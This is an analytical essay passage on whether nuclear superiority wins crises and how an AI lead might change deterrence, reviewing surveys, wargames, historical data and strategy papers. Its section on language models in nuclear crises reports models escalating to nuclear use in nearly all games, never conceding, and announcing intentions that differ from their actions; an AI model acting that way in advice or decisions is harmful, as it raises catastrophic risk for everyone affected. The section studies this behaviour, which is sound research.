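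In the public studies, the comparison between automated and human control is more reliable than the comparison between ambiguous and explicit threats, because respondents were randomly assigned to read about one type of control. Everyone read the ambiguous threat first and the explicit threat second, so some people may have changed their answers because they noticed how the question had changed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this problem is usually small. A bigger problem is that the explicit versions also said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order to his forces. Respondents may have been reacting to the confirmed order as much as to the threat.

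The probabilities are also hard to take literally. An MP who put the chance of a nuclear strike at 38.5 percent and still wanted to cross the line would have to think that abandoning Estonia, a NATO ally, was more than a third as bad as the strike. Some may really have thought so, but others probably gave a number they wouldn't have acted on in a real crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz chose the scenario as a case of aggressive nuclear blackmail, which sceptics such as Sechser and Fuhrmann expect to fail. But NATO could comply by doing nothing, so by Schelling's test the threat is closer to deterrence. It would not qualify for the MCT dataset for the same reason. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a nuclear state can protect what it has just seized than that it can make an opponent give something up.

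Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the side making them. The British public saw Russia as more threatening, and became more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A government might win one confrontation by making such threats but face a better-armed opponent in the next.

### How far citizens resemble officials

Presidents and generals make nuclear decisions, so studies of citizens are useful only if leaders respond to threats in similar ways. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 162 treatment effects measured among both elites and the public. More than 98 percent had the same sign in both groups, and almost 90 percent didn't differ in size.

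Nuclear weapons seem to be an exception. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) reports parallel experiments on two samples of the US public, one taken before the Ukraine war and one after it began, and on a sample of American military officers and strategists. The public was willing to support nuclear use, but the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons, or who thought about them more, answered more like the experts.

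This pattern suggests that some public support for nuclear use comes from people who have given it little thought. Their answers might change during a real crisis, when nobody could ignore the subject. Polls could also make a government's nuclear threats look more believable than they are, since the people who would carry them out are more cautious than the public.

Public opinion might still matter by influencing officials. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) describes an experiment on this influence with UK parliamentarians and with US and UK government employees in policy jobs. The researchers varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike and then asked participants for their own views. The experiment concerns domestic pressure on the side that might use nuclear weapons, and it also does not vary the nuclear balance.

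### A wargame with an advantage over nuclear command

In a wargame, unlike a survey, experts work in teams and respond to each other. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise a series of wargames in which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some teams a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command and control. The players included military officers, government officials and academics from several countries.

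Giving some teams the cyber weapon comes closer to varying superiority than the surveys do, because a team that can stop its opponent from ordering retaliation has some ability to limit damage, however many warheads each side owns. Many of the teams that had the weapon used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams that had it also launched a nuclear attack.

The players' behaviour fits the idea that an advantage in damage limitation makes a state bolder. It doesn't show that the other side would give way, and an opponent that suspected such a weakness might prepare to launch sooner. Wargame players also know that they won't face the consequences of a real war.

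### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, both models chose from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Each also announced an intention, which didn't have to match what it did. The model that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that took a nuclear-level action ran a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made the action more aggressive than the one it chose.

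The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than governments have. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, while no state did so in any of Kroenig's twenty crises. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

Nuclear use rarely made the opponent less aggressive. Payne counted 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued, and the opponent de-escalated after only 4 of them (14 percent, although the main text gives 18 percent). If the turns were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 33 percent, but they came from a small number of games, so the real uncertainty is greater. "De-escalated" means only that the opponent's next action was milder, and it could still be an attack.

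The rules explain much of this. A player that showed restraint after a nuclear strike lost territory, while one that escalated might win. In brinkmanship theory, disaster is far worse than submission. If the two are equally bad (d = s), the resolve formula gives R = 1, and a player should accept any risk of war to avoid submitting. Accidents could even help a player. Twice, an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, which destroyed Gemini both times.

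The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In others, they were told that backing down would lose them their allies or that defeat would end their regime. A human player who believed those instructions might also have escalated.

Payne argues that nuclear superiority gave no leverage to a side unwilling to use it. His main example is GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline but won six of eight when there was one. If the six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, there would have been about a 3 percent chance of all six being in the deadline games, so this is fairly good evidence that something about those games changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. But the deadline games also used different scenarios with higher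 stakes, and the stakes may have been the cause.

Payne's experiment is weaker evidence about superiority. One country always had 1,944 warheads and the other 347, so Payne never compared a large lead with a small one. The country with more warheads was also always the aggressor and had the weaker conventional forces. It won 10 of the 18 games between different models, or 56 percent, with a confidence interval from about 31 to 78 percent. GPT-5.2 seems to have had the smaller arsenal in at least one of its four losses, because quotations from that game show Claude playing the country with more warheads.

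The models may not have treated the lead as large. The stronger side had 85 percent of the two sides' warheads, but the military summary at the start of play put its share of "nuclear power" at 57 percent. The scoring also discounted threats to destroy cities until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which limited what the larger arsenal could achieve through threats alone.

The games do show that a model's restraint in one scenario does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. That matters to anyone considering such systems for advice in a crisis, although newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

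The games are weak evidence about states for reasons beyond their rules. Language models are trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, so their statements about credibility and escalation may imitate Schelling and Kahn. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He recommends calibrating such simulations against human behaviour before using them to draw conclusions about it.

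### Comparing the experiments with the historical record

Superiority can win a crisis only if leaders notice it, it changes how much risk one side will accept, and the weaker side concedes. The experiments test different parts of this chain.

| Study | Participants | What varied | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smetana and colleagues | 1,000 US citizens | Type of threat, and whether the president carried it out | Domestic pressure on the threatening side's resolve |
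| Schwartz and Horowitz | About 1,860 UK citizens and 117 MPs | Explicitness and automation of the threat | The target's perception of the risk and willingness to concede |
| Herzog | UK parliamentarians, US and UK officials | Public support for a nuclear strike | Domestic pressure on officials' resolve |
| Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer | Officers, officials and academics | Ability to hack nuclear command | Whether an advantage makes its owner bolder |
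| Payne | Three language models | Scenario, deadline and opponent | The whole chain, but in models and with fixed arsenals |

None of these experiments tests whether having more warheads makes leaders feel stronger or weaker. Logan's archival work suggests that warhead numbers don't reliably predict how strong leaders feel, since American and Soviet leaders often saw the same balance differently.

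In both the experiments and the historical statistics, nuclear threats have limited power. British MPs became slightly less willing to defend Estonia after an explicit threat, but if the seven-point scale ran from 1 to 7, the average MP still leaned towards crossing Putin's line. The fall in public support from 54 to 45 percent was similarly small. Shifts of this size could change the decision of a divided government, but not of a firmly committed one. This fits the historical record, in which most targets of nuclear states' compellent threats refused to comply.

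Sechser and Fuhrmann found no benefit from having nuclear weapons, while Schwartz and Horowitz found that threatening to use them had an effect. These findings may be compatible, because the historical data mostly concern the influence of an arsenal without an explicit threat, whereas the experiments include the arsenal in every version and vary only the threat.

Surprise could also explain part of the gap, because a respondent who suddenly reads about a nuclear threat resembles the target in Downes and Glaser's surprise model.

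Payne's games don't contradict Kroenig's result either. The side with more warheads won 56 percent of the games, compared with 81 percent of the historical pairs that had a single winner, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Kroenig's superior states usually also had stronger conventional forces, while Payne's had weaker ones. If conventional strength explains much of the historical pattern, the side with more warheads should win less often when its conventional forces are weaker. But with 18 games and those scoring rules, the drop could easily have another cause.

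## What the findings imply for a state whose advantage comes from AI

The studies of nuclear crises mostly counted warheads, and a lead in AI wouldn't add any. It could still change the factors that warhead counts stood in for: how much a state would lose in a nuclear war, what it could take by force, how much it would suffer for punishing an opponent, and how strong each side thinks the other is. The table pairs each factor with the most relevant historical result.

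| Quantity | What AI might change | Historical result | Effect of an AI lead on that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a nuclear war | Finding submarines and mobile missiles, missile defence, attacks on command systems | Superior states won more crises, but large leads in warheads brought no dependable benefit | Superiority could matter more, if AI really limits damage |
| Ability to take the disputed object | Drones, targeting, cyberattacks on military systems | Nuclear weapons didn't make compellent threats more successful | Weakens it, because AI could help a state seize things |
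| Cost of punishing | Cyberattacks on infrastructure, more precise weapons | Most targets refused even when the challenger had a nuclear monopoly | Weakens it somewhat |
| Perceived balance | Capabilities that are secret or hard to measure | American and Soviet leaders often saw the same balance differently | Strengthens it |

### Whether AI could make a nuclear war less costly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two advantages a state might get from AI. With "subnuclear dominance," it could subdue its rivals in many ways, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. With a "strategic monopoly," it would no longer have to fear retaliation. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might produce such a monopoly by exposing submarines, pinpointing mobile launchers or making missile defence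 effective.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how this might happen. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers could find a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. The radar satellites could also track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has prevented states from building all this. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90% by the mid-2030s.

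If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses any spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defence wins. But this assumes one interceptor per missile. If each missile carried 15 cheap decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the warhead, stopping it would take 16 interceptors, or $1.6 million, and the attacker would be ahead again.

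Pimpale's figures for two space launch companies also suggest that a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Research and administration account for roughly 50 to 70 percent of their spending, so if AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale does expect components to get much cheaper, since an instrument that costs over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand, and he expects larger savings in defence. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but only if manufacturing also becomes much cheaper.

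In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that deterrence will hold. He points out that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would all have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, could improve each step, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the whole plan's chance of success.

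The defender also has many ways to respond, some of which don't require AGI. It could build decoys or move its weapons at random. If missile defences became almost perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country instead.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They stressed that some countermeasures are simple. A country can hang netting over its roads to hide mobile launchers, or play recordings of submarines underwater.

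They thought cyberattacks on command systems were the hardest threat to assess. But the American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Cutting off a government also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for use if the country has been destroyed.

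Submarines alone pose a severe problem for an attacker. If the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy said a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Neither side of this debate needs to deny that AI will help find more weapons. Much depends on whether destroying most of an arsenal is useful if some of it survives, which is the old dispute between Kroenig and critics such as Jervis and Glaser. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss from n arriving warheads is

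1,000 × (1 − e^(−n/50))

so that the first few do the most additional harm. An opponent with 600 warheads could inflict a loss of almost exactly 1,000. Destroying 90 percent of them would leave 60, which could still inflict a loss of about 700. With the original stakes, the risk of war that the attacker tolerates would rise only from 2.0 to 2.8 percent. To bring the loss down to 100, it would have to stop all but about five warheads.

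The result is very different against a small arsenal. An opponent with 30 warheads could inflict a loss of about 450. If the attacker destroyed 90 percent of them, the loss would fall to about 60 and the risk it would tolerate would rise from 4 to 29 percent. AI that can find most of an opponent's weapons is therefore much more likely to change a crisis with a country like North Korea than one with Russia. But if damage rose in proportion to the number of warheads, destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would also matter a great deal.

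### How the size of the demand can outweigh the lead

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that AI did cut the leader's loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 100. The resolve formula, R = (w − s)/(w − d), gives the risk each side would tolerate, where w, s and d are again the payoffs from winning, submitting and disaster.

| State | w | s | d | Risk tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader without the AI advantage | 10 | −10 | −1,000 | 2% |
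| Leader with the AI advantage | 10 | −10 | −100 | 18% |
| Target, small demand | 10 | −10 | −1,000 | 2% |
| Target, stakes ten times as high | 100 | −100 | −1,000 | 18% |
| Target, demand threatens its survival | 100 | −900 | −1,000 | 91% |

If the demand is small, the leader tolerates nine times as much risk as the target and should usually win. If the target has ten times as much at stake, the advantage disappears. If the demand threatens the target's survival, the target tolerates a 91 percent risk. To match that, the leader would have to reduce its loss in a nuclear war to 12, compared with the 10 it would lose by giving up.

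The 91 percent figure comes from assuming that losing the state is nearly as bad as a nuclear war. A dictator who expects to be killed after a defeat might see it that way, but most of the population might not. If submission cost the target 300 instead of 900, it would tolerate a 36 percent risk, which is still twice the leading state's figure.

A small demand can also have high stakes for the target if it fears that larger ones will follow. Suppose that giving in is worth −10 to the target, but it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader will later make demands that threaten its survival. Submission is then worth −188 on average, and the target tolerates a risk of almost 20 percent, slightly more than the leader does. A growing AI lead would make this fear reasonable, because the leader could expect to be stronger next year. Strong states have difficulty promising restraint, as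 Sechser found in the 1939 crisis over Finland, and a growing AI lead could therefore make this problem worse.

Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which a state that is losing the conventional fight can still raise the bid by accepting more risk. His example is North Korea. It has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet the United States has been unable to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

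That example fits the last row of the table, since the North Korean government probably thinks its nuclear weapons keep it in power. It is weaker evidence of what the United States could get with a minor demand. The same distinction may explain why Glaser expected superiority to help in a crisis with North Korea while Fearon sees so little benefit from it.

### Taking territory and punishing cheaply

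Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats fail because the weapons are bad at seizing things and at punishing an opponent without serious consequences for the state that uses them. This explanation doesn't apply well to AI, because drones, better targeting and cyberattacks could help with either task. A state that leads in AI might therefore make more effective threats than a state that only has more warheads.

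Fearon accepts part of this. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and thinks a lead in military AI could help a state seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. It could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he expects better targeting to favour the defender overall, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. Cyberattacks may also discourage offensives, since a commander who suspects the enemy has penetrated his systems can't be confident that a complicated operation will work.

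In nearly all of Kroenig's cases, the side with more warheads also had stronger conventional forces. If conventional strength won those crises, an AI lead that improved a state's conventional forces could have a similar effect even if it did not limit nuclear damage.

Faster fighting could make nuclear war either less or more likely. In Schram's model, a short war leaves less time for accidents, and a defender with a 90 percent chance of winning faces a nuclear risk of about 3.5 percent. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that military AI would also leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. If that made the war twice as accident-prone, the risk would rise to 6.7 percent. If AI also made the war end twice as fast, the two effects would cancel out.

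AI might also give a government a way to punish an opponent that it would be more willing to use than a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Using it would produce no fallout and would not break the long tradition of nuclear non-use, so the target would have more reason to believe the threat. But the target could respond to such an attack by raising the risk of nuclear war. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that states' record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, information operations and cyber operations was extremely mixed at best.

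Nuclear strikes could become less destructive too. According to Pimpale, very accurate missiles with small warheads could cut the death toll of an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces from millions to tens of thousands. This would make the threat easier to believe but less frightening. If the target's loss fell from 1,000 to 200, the risk it tolerates would rise from 2.0 to 9.5 percent. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because the target's leaders would also care about losing their nuclear forces and being at the attacker's mercy.

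### An advantage that is hard to show

A target won't concede to an advantage it doesn't believe in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Logan found that governments disagreed about the nuclear balance even during the Cold War, when each side could estimate how many missiles the other had. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and his co-authors at RAND separate AI's effects into several contests, including hiding versus finding and cyber offence versus cyber defence. A state could be ahead in one and behind in another.

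Some advantages also disappear when a state reveals them. If the leader has found a flaw in the target's command network, describing it would let the target fix it, but keeping it secret would give the target no reason to concede. The leader could prove that it can find the target's submarines by sending a list of their positions, but the target would then start operating them differently.

Winter-Levy made a related distinction between hardware and software. Rivals can see and respond when a country covers the ocean in sensors or builds a large missile defence system, but they may not notice if it gets much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. The advantages most useful for a surprise attack may therefore be the least useful for bargaining.

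A hidden lead can also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose the leading state will tolerate an 18 percent risk of war and its target will tolerate 15 percent, but the target thinks the leading state will stop at 2 percent. If the target knew the truth, it would have good reason to concede early. Because it doesn't, it may hold out, expecting the leading state to back down soon, and the risk of war could reach 15 percent before the target concedes.

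Downes and Glaser expect military advantages to matter most when they come as a surprise, and an AI breakthrough could produce such an advantage. But in their clearest case, Japan in 1945, the United States revealed the atomic bomb by using it and could then use it again. A cyberattack might work only once, so revealing it could give only brief leverage.

### How long AI leads last

Published comparisons suggest that the leading American models are only months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023 (range four to fourteen). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that China was once up to five years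 behind and now trailed by only a few months.

Other measures show almost no gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which says the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI, by contrast, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. An American official could cite Epoch and a Chinese official could cite Stanford, and the two could sincerely disagree about who was ahead and by how much.

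Estimates of a lead can differ even when they use the same index. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models whose weights companies keep private. Since January 2026, the open models have been about four months behind, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point lead would be about seven months. Scores jump when new models are released, so any lead measured in months is imprecise.

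The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, seven times as long as the average lead over Chinese AI models, but the United States didn't gain large concessions from it alone. A lead of a few months would leave much less time to build new forces, make demands and wait for an answer.

A short lead could still matter if AI greatly speeds up weapons research. If it made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of research at the present rate. Building and testing the weapons would probably not speed up as much, and Fearon expects the gap between having an idea and using it in a military to remain important. Tests of public models are also weak evidence of what governments have in secret, or of how many copies of a model each country can run. DW notes that American restrictions have limited China's access to the most advanced chips.

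The defender also needs time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest class of American missile submarines, the first of which has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031. A country that suddenly learned that its submarines were easy to find couldn't replace them in seven months. It could build decoys or disperse its mobile launchers much sooner, and perhaps repair weaknesses in its command network.

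Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If the advantage arrives faster, there can be a dangerous period before rivals adapt. His example is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines. Narrow sea passages helped the Navy, but it never located all the submarines at once. AI might create a better opportunity, but the leading state would still have to recognise it, trust the system and decide to act before its opponent caught up.

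### Pre-emption while the lead grows

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage its project, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could become a stable form of deterrence. They also note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

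The United States didn't attack, so the precedent also shows that governments can decide to accept a dangerous change in the balance. Winter-Levy suggested that they might do so again because leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but have little idea how bad losing an AI race would be.

Other writers are less confident that threats of sabotage would be stabilising. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. In another chapter, Karl Mueller writes that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is correct. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about AI progress affect the risks countries take with nuclear forces.

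*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two kinds of pre-emption in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D is the loss if it fails and I is the cost of acting. With D at 1,000 and I at zero, a state with a 90 percent chance of success should attack only for a prize worth more than 111. At 99 percent, the threshold falls to about 10, the value of winning an ordinary dispute in the earlier example. A small improvement in the odds near certainty can therefore make a first strike much more tempting.

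For the AGI race, the model instead assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else completely, so the loser has no second strike and waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Each side therefore has a strong incentive to move first. But if Fearon is right that the loser would keep a working nuclear deterrent, the fear of retaliation would still restrain both sides, and falling behind would be less disastrous.

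*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) rejects the argument that a state should race to build AGI because the first to do so will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It instead recommends making the American AI sector more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. Resilience could make an attack less tempting, but it would do little to reassure a rival that fears for its own nuclear forces.

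A growing lead might also provoke a crisis. A country falling behind in AI could gamble to restore the balance, as Khrushchev may have done in Cuba, even if it expected to lose an ordinary confrontation. In Suh's data, a larger arsenal didn't make opponents less likely to start a crisis.

A rival could also rely more heavily on the danger of accidental war. Winter-Levy mentioned countries driving their mobile launchers faster or letting lower-level commanders order a launch. These measures would make the weapons harder to disable but accidents more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz think their experiments give states some reason to automate nuclear launches. Several governments have said they will keep people in charge of launch decisions, but Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they haven't agreed on what this means in practice. An AI lead could therefore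 reduce the damage from a nuclear war while making one more likely.

### How far the historical record carries over

*Standoffs* lists only seven threats between nuclear powers, so the evidence on them is thin even before it is applied to AI. All the crises in Kroenig's data happened when people found targets, analysed warnings and made the decisions, and when leads in weapons usually changed over years. A statistical pattern from that period might not hold if AI changed the balance within months.

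Large leads in warheads are also a poor guide to the effects of a strategic monopoly, because a state with fifty times as many warheads as its opponent could still lose several cities to retaliation. An AI system that reliably prevented all retaliation would remove that risk, and no nuclear power in the crisis data clearly had that ability against another.

The closest comparison is threats against countries that had no nuclear weapons, because a perfect first strike would leave a nuclear-armed target in nearly the same position. Challengers with a nuclear monopoly got everything they demanded without using force in only 16 percent of cases. Removing the fear of nuclear retaliation would therefore not guarantee that a leader's threats worked. But many of those demands concerned limited disputes, and none of the challengers had the kind of control over its rivals that Hendrycks and colleagues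 imagine.

However, nuclear monopolists often got their way later by fighting. A state with a strategic monopoly and much better conventional forces might do so too, even against a country that nuclear weapons had previously protected. Its threats could still fail about as often as before, but refusing them would be much more dangerous.
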